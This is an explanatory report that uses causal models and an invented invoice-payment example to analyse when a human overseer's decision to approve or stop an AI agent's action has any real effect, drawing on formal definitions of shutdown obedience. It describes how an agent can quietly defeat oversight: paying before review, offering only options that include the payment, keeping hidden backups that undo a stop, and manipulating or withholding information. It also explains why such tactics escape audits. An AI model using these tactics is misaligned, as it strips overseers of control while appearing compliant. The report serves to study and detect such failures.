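# How AI policies can make human oversight decisions causally idle

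## A human decision as a variable in a causal model

Human oversight of an AI system often consists of one decision, whether to allow or stop an action the system proposes. That decision gives the person control only if what happens next depends on it. An AI agent (a system that takes actions, such as sending messages or moving money) can behave in a way that breaks this dependence. The person still sees the request and makes a choice, but either choice leads to the same outcome. This condition can be defined exactly using causal models, which are used in statistics and computer science to work out the effects of an outside change to a system.

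In an example invented for this report, an agent drafts a payment for each invoice a company receives, and a supervisor either approves the payment (H = 1) or stops it (H = 0). Y = 1 if the money leaves the account, and Y = 0 if it stays. The example's numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Variables, policies and interventions

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that gives its value. The function's inputs are the variable's direct causes, called its parents, and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each parent to the variable it affects. In the payment case, an arrow runs from the quality of the invoice, Q, to H, because the supervisor reads the invoice before deciding. If the agent reads it too, there is also an arrow from Q to Y. Whether there is an arrow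 from H to Y depends on how the agent behaves.

That last arrow is awkward for an ordinary causal model because the agent's behaviour is what's in question. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a structural causal influence model, in which the agent's decision variables have no function until the agent selects one. The selected function, called the policy, specifies what the agent does for everything it might observe. It can include its own noise term, which lets the agent act randomly. Once the policy is in place, the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and causal questions about it have definite answers.

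Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model the shutdown of an AI system this way. The agent acts (D1), the human asks for shutdown or does not (H), the agent acts again (D2), and the system shuts down or keeps running (S). They separate D2 from S because an agent may try to shut down and fail, for instance if helper agents it created earlier keep running. The payment case has the same structure: the agent drafts the payment, the supervisor decides, the agent sends or withholds the order to the bank, and the money leaves or stays. Although the human makes a decision in both cases, the model gives H a function of its own, like any other part of the agent's environment, because the policy under study is the agent's.

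The intervention do(H=0) replaces the function that normally determines H with the constant 0. This removes the arrows into H but leaves the downstream functions unchanged. So do(H=0) represents a stop that happens regardless of what the invoice looked like.

The agent's policy stays fixed throughout. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) distinguishes interventions made before an agent has its policy, to which it can adapt, from interventions made afterwards, to which it cannot. Here do(H=h) always comes afterwards, so the agent still sees the stop and reacts as its policy prescribes, but it cannot change the policy. In a test on a real system, an agent that expects an audit next week might follow a different policy that week, and the audit would then measure the wrong one.

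A second practical problem, which Heckerman and Shachter point out in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, is that whether an action counts as a clean intervention on a variable is itself a causal question. Their example is an attempt to learn whether wealth makes a person happy by giving them a large sum of stolen money and telling them it is stolen. For most people the theft would affect happiness directly, so the experiment changes two things at once. An auditor who forces a stop through a channel that the agent can recognise as a test has the same problem.

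### Why agreement in the records proves little

Suppose 80 of 100 invoices are sound and 20 are faulty. The supervisor approves 72 of the sound ones and 2 of the faulty ones. The agent never looks at her answers. It checks each invoice itself and pays only the sound ones.

Her decisions have no effect on which payments go out, although the two are correlated. Of the 74 payments she approved, 72 (97%) went out, and of the 26 she decided to stop, 8 (31%) went out. The outcome matched her decision in 90 cases out of 100 because she and the agent both read the invoice. But the same 80 sound invoices get paid whether we set her decision to approve every payment, do(H=1), or to stop every payment, do(H=0), so the probability of payment is 0.8 either way.

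Two formulas show where the difference lies:

P(Y=1 | H=h) = Σ_q P(Q=q | H=h) · P(Y=1 | Q=q, H=h)

P(Y=1 | do(H=h)) = Σ_q P(Q=q) · P(Y=1 | Q=q, H=h)

Only the weights differ, because seeing a stop is evidence of a faulty invoice (18 of the 26 stopped invoices are faulty), whereas imposing a stop doesn't change how many invoices are faulty. The second line is an instance of what *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) calls the g-formula, which recovers the effect of an intervention from records alone if the causal graph is known and no common cause is missing from it. An auditor with Q on file could therefore catch this agent by looking only at sound invoices, where all 72 approved payments and all 8 stopped ones went out.

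A better supervisor makes the auditor's job harder. If she approves exactly the sound invoices, H and Y agree in all 100 cases, and the file no longer contains a sound invoice that she stopped. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) studies an extreme version, in which variables always agree because each copies another along the branches of a tree. With n variables there are n^(n−1) such trees, and all produce identical observational data. Interventions distinguish them, because setting one variable to 0 also sets everything downstream of it to 0 and leaves the rest as random as before. For a related family of models, Emadi proves that no number of passive observations gives any information about the hidden structure.

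Carey and Everitt's definitions reflect the same gap. They call an agent obedient if P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, meaning that imposing a shutdown request always results in shutdown. An agent is obedient "on distribution" if a request and a failure to shut down never occur together when the request is not imposed. In the payments case, the agent that ignores a flawless supervisor meets this weaker definition but fails the stronger one, since 80% of the money would still leave under an imposed stop.

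### Causally idle decisions, and degrees of idleness

Under a policy π, the human decision is causally idle for the outcome Y if

P^π(Y=y | do(H=h)) = P^π(Y=y | do(H=h′)) for every outcome y and every pair of options h and h′.

An agent can make the supervisor's decision, H, idle by acting first, by making every option lead to the same outcome, or by keeping a backup in reserve. Manipulation changes which option the supervisor picks, while idleness concerns the effect of that choice.

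With an obedient agent, the money leaves with probability 1 under do(H=1) and probability 0 under do(H=0), so the decision has the largest possible effect. Obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense does not rule out idleness, however, because their condition covers only what happens after a request to stop. An agent that never pays anyone meets the payment version of this condition, but the supervisor's decision is idle because no money leaves whether she approves or refuses.

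Exact equality is a demanding condition, and most real cases will fall somewhere in between. A graded version takes the largest difference that changing H can make to the probability of any outcome or set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome and two options it comes to

degree of influence = |P^π(Y=1 | do(H=1)) − P^π(Y=1 | do(H=0))|,

with 0 for an idle decision and 1 for one that settles the matter. Comparing an outcome's distribution across different settings of a variable is also how *External Validity* (2015) describes assessing whether a treatment works. Statisticians call this particular measure of difference the total variation distance, and Emadi uses it to compare the answers that two causal models give about the same intervention. Suppose an agent pays whenever the supervisor approves and heeds a random 30% of her stops. The money then leaves with probability 1 or 0.7, and her influence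 is 0.3.

The measure captures how much the supervisor's decision changes what the agent does, but ignores the direction of the change. An agent that always does the reverse of what she decides also gives her an influence of 1. If she found out, she could still fully control the accounts by entering the opposite of the decision she wanted carried out.

### The agent that tosses a coin

Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin for each payment, out of the supervisor's sight. It follows her decision on heads and does the opposite on tails. The payment therefore goes through on heads if she approves it and on tails if she stops it. Either way the probability is one half, so her decision is causally idle by the definition above.

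Yet in every case, the outcome would have been the opposite had she decided differently. If the coin shows heads, approving sends the money and stopping keeps it. If it shows tails, approving keeps the money and stopping sends it. She still cannot control the outcome, because neither choice makes the result she wants more likely.

Claims about single cases belong to a different level of causal reasoning. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the three standard levels, which are association, intervention and counterfactual. Each needs stronger assumptions than the one before. The payment records are at the level of association, and do(H=h) is at the level of intervention. "The money would have stayed had she stopped it" is a counterfactual because it changes only H and keeps every noise term, including the coin, at its actual value. A decision is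 idle in every single case if no possible setting of the noise makes the outcome differ between options.

Heckerman and Shachter call such an outcome "unresponsive" to the decision. They prove that an unresponsive outcome is also probabilistically independent of the decision, and they use a bet on a fair coin to show that the converse fails. The chance of winning is one half whether the bettor picks heads or tails, but on any given toss the pick determines whether the bettor wins.

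Some bookkeeping makes the relation exact. For a single payment with the noise held fixed, the agent can only be doing one of four things: never paying, always paying, obeying or inverting. These are the four functions from one yes-or-no variable to another that *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* works with. Write n, a, o and i for the shares of payments of each kind. Then

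- P(Y=1 | do(H=1)) = a + o
- P(Y=1 | do(H=0)) = a + i
- degree of influence = |o − i|
- share of cases in which the outcome depends on H = o + i

A decision is therefore idle in distribution whenever o = i, but idle in every case only when both are zero. The coin-tossing agent has o = i = ½, so the human decision is idle only in distribution.

| Policy | P(Y=1) if approved | P(Y=1) if stopped | Degree of influence | Cases that depend on H |
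|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 1 | 0 | 1 | all |
| Ignores her, pays sound invoices | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | none |
| Heeds a random 30% of stops | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Inverts | 0 | 1 | 1 | all |
| Tosses a coin to obey or invert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | all |

Experiments on H cannot distinguish the coin-tosser from an agent that ignores the supervisor and tosses a coin to decide whether to pay. Emadi analyses what is in effect the same pair. In one case, the output equals a fair random bit. In the other, it equals the random bit when the input is 0 and the opposite bit when the input is 1. Every intervention on the variables gives identical distributions for both, so no number of such experiments can tell them apart. *3 layer causal hierarchy* makes the same distinction, explaining that randomised trials can estimate the effects of interventions, but counterfactuals require knowledge of the functions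 or their properties.

Experiments do narrow the range of possible values for the share of cases in which payment depends on H. If p₁ and p₀ are the two probabilities of payment, this share lies between |p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀. It could be anywhere from 0 to 40% if both probabilities are 0.8, and anywhere from 0 to 100% if both are 0.5. When the degree of influence is 1, the range shrinks to a single value. If a software agent's engineers can replay a case with the same random numbers and the opposite decision, they may be able to check more directly whether payment depends on H.

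### Idle for what, when, and under which policy

A claim that the supervisor's decision is idle must name an outcome. The agent that ignores her may still copy her decision accurately into the audit file, so H is idle for the payment but determines what the file records. In the coin case, H is idle for Y alone but not for the coin and the payment taken together, because the probability that the coin lands heads and the money leaves is one half if she approves and zero if she stops the payment.

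The supervisor's influence also depends on the context in which it is measured. Suppose that 95% of invoices are under $10,000, and that the agent obeys her on those but pays all the larger ones regardless. Her influence is 0.95 averaged over all payments, but zero over the large ones. Averaging can also understate her influence. If she could see the coin before deciding, her influence would be calculated separately for heads and for tails, and it would be 1 in each case. Showing her the coin would therefore give her complete control without changing the agent's policy. It is natural to judge whether she can steer based on what she knows when she decides.

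Whether a human decision has a causal effect can depend on when the outcome is measured. If a reviewer stops a payment but it goes out anyway the following Monday, her decision has full effect on Friday's balance and none on the balance at the end of the month.

Heckerman and Shachter argue that causal claims in general depend on which decisions are available. A supervisor whose choice between approving and stopping is idle may still have power if she could also close the agent's access to the bank.

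Whether a human decision is causally idle depends on both the agent's policy and the setting, and the setting alone may make it idle. If an account is empty, no money leaves it whatever the overseer decides, and this holds under every policy the agent could have. To attribute the idleness to the agent, one has to find another policy, available to it in the same circumstances, under which the overseer's decision would have affected the outcome.

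## Three ways an agent can remove a decision's effect

When the agent obeys, the payment Y follows the supervisor's decision H, so Y = H, and the money is sent if she approves and kept if she refuses. An agent can replace that equation with one in which her decision makes no difference. It can pay before she decides, offer her only options that include the payment, or set up an arrangement that makes the payment if she refuses. Each method reduces her influence to zero in a different way, so each requires a different change to restore it.

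### Acting first

Suppose the agent sends the money at nine in the morning and the supervisor reviews the invoice at noon. Let A = 1 if the agent has already paid by noon. Then

Y = A,

where A depends only on what the agent knew at nine. The supervisor can still read the invoice and enter a stop, and the agent may accept the stop and send nothing further. The money has left all the same.

The agent makes two choices in Carey and Everitt's model. The later one may be faultless here, but the earlier one has left the agent unable to comply, which is a different problem from being unwilling. An agent can also remove the effect of an approval. If it lets a payment deadline pass before noon, A = 0 and her approval comes too late.

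An agent can act first without planning to get around the supervisor, simply because it is fast. Burak Oktenli makes this point about military systems in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. If a system acts by default while a person watches over it, the person has no say in whatever it finishes before they can step in. Oktenli adds that harm can build up from steps that each look permissible, and checking one action at a time misses the sequence. For example, a payment might take three routine steps, the second of which commits the company to paying. If the agent consults the supervisor only before the third, she is too late to prevent the commitment, even though the step that looks like the payment hasn't happened yet.

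Oktenli proposes a fixed waiting period before any high-stakes action, after which the system aborts unless it has received authorisation. In the payment case, the money would then stay where it is if nobody responded. He presents this as a design requirement and gives no test results. It also depends on the system starting the wait at the right step, because a wait before the third step of the payment would achieve nothing.

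Whether an early act settles the outcome also depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Suppose the bank recalls payments on request until midnight, and the agent requests a recall whenever the supervisor enters a stop. Her decision then determines the next day's balance, even though the money left at nine.

Whether an action is "early" depends on which review it is compared with. Carey and Everitt suggest treating a long interaction as a series of single-step problems, in which everything the agent has done so far counts as its earlier choice. An agent that obeys Monday's stops and then sends Tuesday's payments on Monday evening has acted after Monday's review but before Tuesday's.

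### Offering options that lead to the same outcome

Now suppose the agent sends nothing early and carries out exactly what the supervisor picks. The invoice is for $8,000. The agent offers to pay it in full today (H = 1) or in two halves on Friday (H = 0). Whether the supplier gets the money by the end of the week is then

Y = g(H), with g(0) = g(1) = 1.

Her choice has a real effect on which plan the agent carries out. It has none on Y, because g is constant.

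Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, discusses an example by McDermott that has the same structure. A dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so he sets off his bomb with his left hand. The bite affects how he presses the trigger, and the explosion depends on whether he presses it, but the bite doesn't change the chance of an explosion. This can happen because the middle variable has three possible values (right hand, left hand, not at all) and the bite only moves it between the two that end in an explosion. Similarly, "no payment" is a possible plan, but neither of the supervisor's options leads to it.

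Sometimes the agent has no alternative to propose. If the company has signed a contract and must pay this week, every lawful plan includes the payment. As with the empty account, the decision is then idle because of the situation, not because of the agent.

### How finely to describe the outcome

The supervisor with two payment plans has a degree of influence of 1 over the date and number of transfers, but 0 over whether $8,000 leaves by the end of the week. So whether her decision is idle depends on how finely one describes the outcome.

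Treating several outcomes as one can lower a decision's degree of influence but never raise it. Any question about the coarse outcome, such as "has the money gone by Friday night?", can also be answered from the fine one, so the largest difference the overseer can make to the fine outcome is at least as large as the largest she can make to the coarse one. Almost every decision changes something if the description is fine enough, if only the log entry that records it, but no decision can change an outcome as coarse as "the company either pays or doesn't pay", which is true whatever anyone chooses.

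The causal model doesn't determine which description to use. One natural option is to describe outcomes by what the person cares about. Carey and Everitt's model contains a variable U for the human's utility, so one could treat outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. Suppose the invoice is fraudulent and paying on Friday would earn the company $5 in interest. She still has a choice between the plans, but it is worth only $5, whereas a plan without the payment would have saved $8,000.

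Whether a decision is idle therefore depends on what the person cares about. Choosing the date gives real control to a treasurer worried about Tuesday's cash balance, but none to an auditor trying to prevent fraud.

### Keeping a backup

An agent with a backup honours the stop. It withdraws the order, and that order never goes out. A standing arrangement then pays the supplier anyway. Let B = 1 if the arrangement pays. Then

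Y = H or B, where B = 1 only if H = 0.

If she approves, the original order pays. If she stops it, the backup pays. Y = 1 either way.

Unlike with an early payment, her decision here has two real effects on the outcome, and they cancel. H and B are never both 1, so "or" works like addition:

Y = H + B, and B = 1 − H.

Changing H from 0 to 1 adds 1 to Y directly and subtracts 1 by switching the backup off. In Weinberger's general case, the cause affects an intermediate variable with strength α, the intermediate variable affects the outcome with strength β, and the cause affects the outcome directly with strength γ. The two paths cancel when αβ = −γ. For the backup, α = −1, β = 1 and γ = 1.

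In this version the backup responds to the stop. An agent could instead check whether the supplier has the money and try again if not, more like a thermostat. Weinberger (2023) argues in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* that such systems need a different model from the one used for two fixed effects that happen to offset each other, because the systems keep responding to the quantity they hold steady.

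The difference affects what can trigger the backup. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) describes a candle placed near a room thermostat. The furnace output drops and the rest of the room cools, although nothing in the system detects candles. The thermostat responds only to its own temperature, whatever the cause. Likewise, an agent that retries until the supplier has been paid will undo a supervisor's stop just as it would make up for a bank outage, without needing any representation of the supervisor. Cutting the link between her decision and the backup would disable the version that responds to the stop, but not the one that responds to the missing payment.

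### Telling the three apart

| Policy | Equation | P(Y=1) under do(H=0) | P(Y=1) under do(H=1) | Change that restores the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | Y = H | 0 | 1 | None needed |
| Acts first | Y = A, with A = 1 | 1 | 1 | Undo the early payment and hold the order for review |
| Equalises the options | Y = g(H), with g always 1 | 1 | 1 | Add a plan without the payment |
| Keeps a backup | Y = H or B, with B = 1 only if H = 0 | 1 | 1 | Disable the backup |

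An experiment that changes only the supervisor's decision gives the same result for the last three policies, so an engineer has to make a second change and test the decision again to find out which one the agent is following. If her stops work once the backup is disabled, the backup was blocking them. If the agent pays at nine or her menu contains only payments, her stops still won't work with the backup disabled.

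To undo an early payment, the agent has to get the money back and keep the order pending until she answers. If it gets the money back but treats the invoice as closed, no money leaves whether she approves or not, so her decision is idle again, with Y fixed at 0.

The test gets harder when an agent combines mechanisms. One equation covers all the cases in the table:

Y = A or g(H) or B,

where g(H) is 1 if the plan she picked includes the payment. Her stop works only if the agent hasn't paid early, the plan she picked leaves the payment out, and no backup pays. If an agent both pays early and keeps a backup, undoing the early payment changes nothing, and neither does disabling the backup. An engineer who tried each change separately would wrongly clear both.

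The results can still mislead when the mechanisms are unreliable. Suppose the agent pays early 60% of the time, and its backup works 90% of the time, independently of the early payments. A stop then keeps the money in the account with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, so her degree of influence is 0.04. Ending the early payments alone raises it only to 0.1, but if the engineer has already disabled the backup, ending them raises it from 0.4 to 1, so the first result on its own could make the early payments look unimportant.

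The test also assumes that the rest of the policy stays the same. If the agent replaces a disabled backup with a new one, the supervisor's influence remains zero even though the engineer found the right mechanism.

### What an observer sees while the supervisor approves

As long as the supervisor approves everything, all four policies in the table produce the same decisions and payments. An early payment may still be detectable, because its timestamp comes before the approval. Anyone who reads the two plans can see that both contain the payment. A backup does nothing until the supervisor refuses, so before then it looks like perfect obedience.

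Carey and Everitt's weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", gives no protection here, because every agent meets it if the human never asks the agent to stop.

How long a backup stays hidden depends on how often she stops a payment. If she stops each one with probability 2%, independently of the others, the chance that she stops none of the first 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 100 payments it is about 13%. A single stop can expose a reliable backup if someone checks whether the money stayed in the account. Checking that the agent withdrew the order isn't enough, because the agent does withdraw it and the backup makes the payment anyway.

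Her decision is causally idle even before the backup has paid anyone. This does not settle whether a backup that has not yet paid already takes something away from her.

### When a real connection leaves no correlation

Methods for inferring causal structure from records usually rely on two assumptions. The causal Markov condition is, roughly, that variables with no causal connection are uncorrelated. Faithfulness is roughly the converse, that variables with a causal connection are correlated, which Kennaway summarizes as "no causation without correlation".

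Acting first is compatible with faithfulness, because no arrow runs from H to Y and the two are uncorrelated once an auditor controls for invoice quality. Equalising the options violates faithfulness along a single causal chain, as in the dog bite example. A backup violates it through two paths that cancel each other out.

Cancelling paths are the harder violation to detect. Weinberger explains that no causal graph fits the whole pattern of correlations in the dog-bite case, so an analyst at least learns that something is wrong. With two cancelling paths, a false graph can fit perfectly. Suppose the backup sometimes pays slightly too much or too little, so that B = 1 − H + noise and therefore Y = 1 + noise. The payment is then correlated with the backup but not with the supervisor's decision. The same pattern would appear if the decision and the payment were unrelated causes of the backup's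 activity, and a method that assumes faithfulness would return that explanation.

That false graph correctly shows that her decision has no overall effect on the payment, but it shows the wrong cause. An auditor who trusted it might look for a disconnected stop button, but the button works and the backup undoes the result.

A decision can also be very effective without correlating with the outcome. The best-known example is from economics. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), a Wall Street Journal article, Milton Friedman wrote that the US Federal Reserve appeared to have acquired a thermostat around 1985. According to his figures, quoted by Econlib, the velocity of money (how often a dollar changes hands) rose from 1988 to 1997, and the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity then fell, the Fed raised money growth to 7.5% a year. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady. Someone who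 compared only money growth and inflation would see money growth more than double while inflation barely moved, and might conclude that money has no effect on prices.

In a blog post that The American Prospect quotes, Nick Rowe makes the same point with the example of a driver who tries to hold a constant speed on a hilly road. A passenger who knows nothing about cars sees the pedal go up and down while the speed stays the same. The pedal keeps the speed constant, but the passenger can't tell this from watching, because they would see the same thing if the pedal were disconnected and something else controlled the speed.

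Kennaway shows the pattern in a simulation of a simple controller, whose output counteracts a disturbance to hold a quantity steady. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the quantity's correlation was 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, although both variables directly affect the quantity. The output and the disturbance are not directly connected, but their correlation was −0.999. Collecting more data or varying the controller's settings does not remove the pattern.

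Either the supervisor or the agent could be the controller in such a system. If the supervisor is the controller, she keeps spending on budget by approving more when prices fall and less when they rise, so her decisions matter a great deal. If the agent is the controller, the supervisor's stops are the disturbance and the backup cancels them. In both cases, the records show steady spending that is uncorrelated with her decisions. Setting her decisions from outside distinguishes the two cases, because spending drifts off budget in the first and doesn't change in the second.

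Kennaway describes a version of this experiment called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The experimenter changes something that should affect a quantity and checks whether the quantity moves. If it hardly moves, something must be counteracting the change, and the experimenter then looks for what compensated. The test only works if the controller can counteract the change. Stopping one order and tracking the money could expose a backup, but freezing all of the company's accounts would keep the money in place and reveal nothing about the agent.

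### Why exact cancellation is not a fluke

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines defended faithfulness by proving that the coefficients that cancel exactly have measure zero. If the strengths of the two paths were drawn at random, they would almost never cancel exactly.

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, replies that systems don't get their coefficients from a random draw. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people use them constantly. Organisms that hold their internal state steady survive because their mechanisms balance. Andersen's example is a group of sea slugs living in estuaries, where salinity varies widely. Two ion pumps together keep the salt balance inside the slugs' muscle cells steady, so internal and external salinity look unrelated across the range of salinity in which the slugs normally live.

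The argument carries over to an agent if something selects for completed payments. A backup that paid only half of each stopped invoice would leave the payment incomplete, so an agent that plans for full payment has a reason to make the backup offset the stop exactly. Whether training selects for such plans is an empirical question, and the sea slug case provides no evidence on it.

Weinberger accepts that deliberate cancellation happens but argues that it leaves statistical evidence. In one example, a city improves its roads, expects faster driving to cause more deaths, and hires just enough police to offset the increase. Road quality and deaths are then uncorrelated. But the cancellation depends on the city's hiring decision. A model that includes this decision also covers cases where the city hired too few officers or none, and across all the cases it covers, road quality and deaths are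 correlated again.

An auditor could use the same idea to look for a backup without running new experiments. If the file includes periods or agents without the backup, the supervisor's stops will have worked in those cases, and her decisions will correlate with the payments even among invoices of equal quality. The method fails if every agent in the file has the same backup.

### How open disobedience differs

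An agent can also ignore the stop. It reads H = 0 and sends the payment anyway, so the payment goes out with probability 1 under either setting of H, as it does under the other three policies.

These three methods differ from open disobedience at the step the supervisor is watching. An openly disobedient agent sends an order after she has stopped it. An agent that has paid early has no order left to send, one that equalised the options carries out the plan she picked exactly, and one with a backup withdraws the order as instructed. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent followed the supervisor's next instruction will find nothing wrong with any of the three.

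Carey and Everitt's full obedience condition is harder to satisfy, because it depends on whether the system ends up shut down, regardless of the agent's last action. Applied to payments, it rules out early payment and backups as well as open disobedience. It is less relevant to equalised options, because a choice between two payment plans contains no request to stop.

If the stop button were connected directly to the bank, the agent could no longer openly disobey it. Carey and Everitt's model allows for such a connection, as when someone unplugs a robot and its later choices no longer matter. The connection wouldn't recover money sent at nine or add a plan to the menu, and it would stop a backup only if it also covered whatever the backup uses to pay.

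Disobedience doesn't always make a decision idle. If an agent inverts every decision, for example, its behavior still depends on what the human decides. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot policy that manipulates the user and then inverts the user's requests in the same way.

A backup can closely resemble open disobedience. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it, which may respond to a shutdown request by opening a new chat window. The chatbot is disobeying if it decides to open the window after receiving the request, but the window is a backup if the chatbot arranged it in advance. The user sees the same thing either way. One way to tell the cases apart is to make the chatbot do nothing after the request, since a window arranged in advance would still open.

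### Decisions that work for some options or for a while

A supervisor may have more than two options, and only some of them may work. Suppose she can pay the $8,000 invoice in full, cut it to half, or reject it, and the agent treats a rejection as a cut. The company then pays $8,000 if she chooses full payment and $4,000 if she chooses either of the others. Her degree of influence is still 1, because switching from full payment to a cut always changes the amount, even though she can't bring the payment down to zero. Only a pairwise comparison of the options shows that the choice between cutting and rejecting is idle.

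Other decisions work only for a while, like the stop that held on Friday but not on the following Monday. In Weinberger's trial-and-error version of the road example, the city improves the roads, sees deaths rise, and hires police until deaths return to their old level. The road improvements affect deaths at first but not in the long run. Weinberger argues in a 2023 paper that short-run and long-run models of such a system can both be correct, as long as each is applied at its own time scale.

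A backup therefore removes the effect of a supervisor's decision only if it acts quickly enough. In Kennaway's main simulations, the controller settles within about 0.01 seconds and the disturbances vary over about a second, so it cancels nearly all of them. When Kennaway slowed the controller's settling time to one second and used disturbances that varied over a tenth of a second, the controller could no longer keep up, and the pattern of correlations was completely different. Likewise, if a deposit is due on Friday and the backup can't pay until Monday, the supervisor's stop on Thursday still prevents the deposit from being paid on time.

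Without such a deadline, a three-day stop only gives her more time. That is useful if she can use it to find and disable the backup, but if she never learns that the backup exists, the money leaves on the fourth day, as it would have whatever she decided.

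## The view that the person must be able to steer

Suppose the supervisor and the agent both judge every invoice correctly. The 80 sound invoices get paid and the 20 faulty ones don't, whether the agent obeys her decisions or never looks at them. On one view of human control, which kind of agent she has still matters a great deal, because she controls the payments only if a different decision from her would change them, and a run of good results can't establish that.

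The argument for this view is that oversight is needed for the invoices the agent gets wrong. Carey and Everitt start from such cases, which can come from an error in the agent's beliefs, objective or behaviour. Engineers fix the errors they know about, so many of those that remain have never shown up in the records. The supervisor can stop such an error when she sees it, even if nobody predicted it, but only if the agent obeys her. Otherwise the company has to rely on the agent's own judgement, which may be faulty.

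Her aims can change as well. The company might run short of cash in March and want to hold back invoices it would have paid in February. An obedient agent adjusts the same day, but one that ignores her and pays every sound invoice keeps paying until somebody rewrites it.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, suggests that calling a system controllable by an overseer presumably means that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the agent does. He compares this with research on fairness, where some of the earliest definitions were statistical and later ones were causal. In causal terms, a lending system is fair if an applicant's race has no effect on the decision, whereas controllability requires that an effect be present. Requiring only some effect is weak, since an agent that does the opposite of every instruction also meets the requirement. A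 usable definition therefore has to specify which effect the instructions should have.

### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt do this for a single instruction, the request to shut down. They think that solving this case is probably the key to the general one, because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. Their model, which they call a shutdown problem, has one agent with two decisions and must contain the path

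D1 ⇢ H ⇢ D2 ⇢ S ⇢ U.

As before, D1 and D2 are the agent's decisions before and after the human's request. H = 0 is a request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the agent and any other agents it created have shut down. U is the human's utility, which measures how well things turn out for them, with 0 as neutral. A policy is "beneficial" if it gives the human an expected utility of at least 0.

The path shows only that one variable can affect another. A policy can set D2 regardless of H, so a decision can be idle even in a shutdown problem.

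Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the same name for the wider engineering task of designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Carey and Everitt's conditions don't require competence.

The running example is a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation, and half would be better off without it. If the chatbot keeps running, users who value the conversation get a payoff of 1 and the others get −1. Shutdown gives everyone 0. Users who aren't manipulated ask for shutdown exactly when they don't value the conversation. The chatbot can also manipulate users, which flips every request. If it doesn't manipulate them and does as they ask, half get 1 and half get 0, for an average of ½.

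### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- Obedience: P^π(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1
- Vigilance: if E^π[U | pa] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa], then H = 0
- Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Here π is the agent's policy, pa is everything the human can see when deciding, and U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if the system were forced to shut down. An agent is obedient if imposing a shutdown request always leads to shutdown. The human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they can see, letting the policy run has lower expected utility than shutting down. An agent is cautious if shutdown would leave the human at the neutral level or above, on average. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and its policy makes the human vigilant with probability 1.

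Each condition rules out a failure that the other two allow. Suppose a chatbot leaves its users alone but does the opposite of what they ask. Users who dislike it ask it to shut down, but it keeps running, so they get −1. Users who like it say nothing, but it shuts down, so they get 0. The average is −½. These users are vigilant, and a forced shutdown would not harm them, so obedience is the only condition missing.

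Suppose instead that the chatbot manipulates its users and then obeys them perfectly. The users who dislike it no longer ask for shutdown, and the ones who like it do. The average is again −½, even though the chatbot passes the obedience test every time, because people are asking for the wrong thing.

Caution deals with an agent that makes itself indispensable. Suppose an agent has taken over a company's payroll so completely that nobody else can run it. The agent now costs the company $2,000 a month more than it is worth, but shutting it down would cost $10,000. It would shut down at once if its supervisor asked. She doesn't ask, and vigilance doesn't require her to, because keeping the agent costs less than shutting it down. The company therefore loses $2,000 even though the agent is obedient and the supervisor is vigilant. The agent fails only caution, because the expected result of shutting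 it down is −$10,000.

Two of the three conditions depend on what the human values, and vigilance also depends on how the human behaves. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the agent and a particular person. The same agent might be shutdown instructable with an attentive supervisor but not with one who approves everything without reading it. A supervisor who asks for shutdown every time is vigilant however little she knows, so vigilance doesn't require good judgement. If she knows more about what the agent will do, she can ask less often without missing a case that matters.

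Vigilance is also weaker than it sounds, because it depends on average outcomes given what the supervisor can see. Suppose 99 of 100 invoices are sound and each is worth $100 to the company, while one is fraudulent and would cost $8,000. If the supervisor can recognise the fraud, she stops it and the company gains $9,900. If the agent withholds the details so that all 100 look alike, approving them all still gains the company $1,900, or $19 per invoice. Given what she can see, letting the agent run is better than shutting it down, so she counts as vigilant even though she approves the fraud. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. The definition supports only the narrower claim that the agent can't do so to the point where letting it run is worse on average than shutting it down.

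### Why the conditions guarantee a non-negative result

Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial (their Proposition 6). In the proof, they sort the situations the human might face into two groups.

In the first group, letting the policy run is expected to be worse than shutting the system down. Vigilance means the human asks for shutdown, and obedience means the system shuts down. The human therefore gets what shutdown would have given. In the second group, letting the policy run is at least as good as shutdown, because otherwise the situation would belong to the first group. So in every situation the human does at least as well as under shutdown, and averaging over all of them gives

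E^π[U] ≥ E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

"Letting the policy run" includes whatever the policy does when the human asks it to stop. If the human is certain to ask and the agent is certain to comply, letting the policy run has the same result as shutting it down, so neither is worse. Oddly, this means the first group is empty when the agent is obedient and the human is vigilant. The proof still works, but it shows that vigilance matters with an obedient agent in the situations where the human might stay silent.

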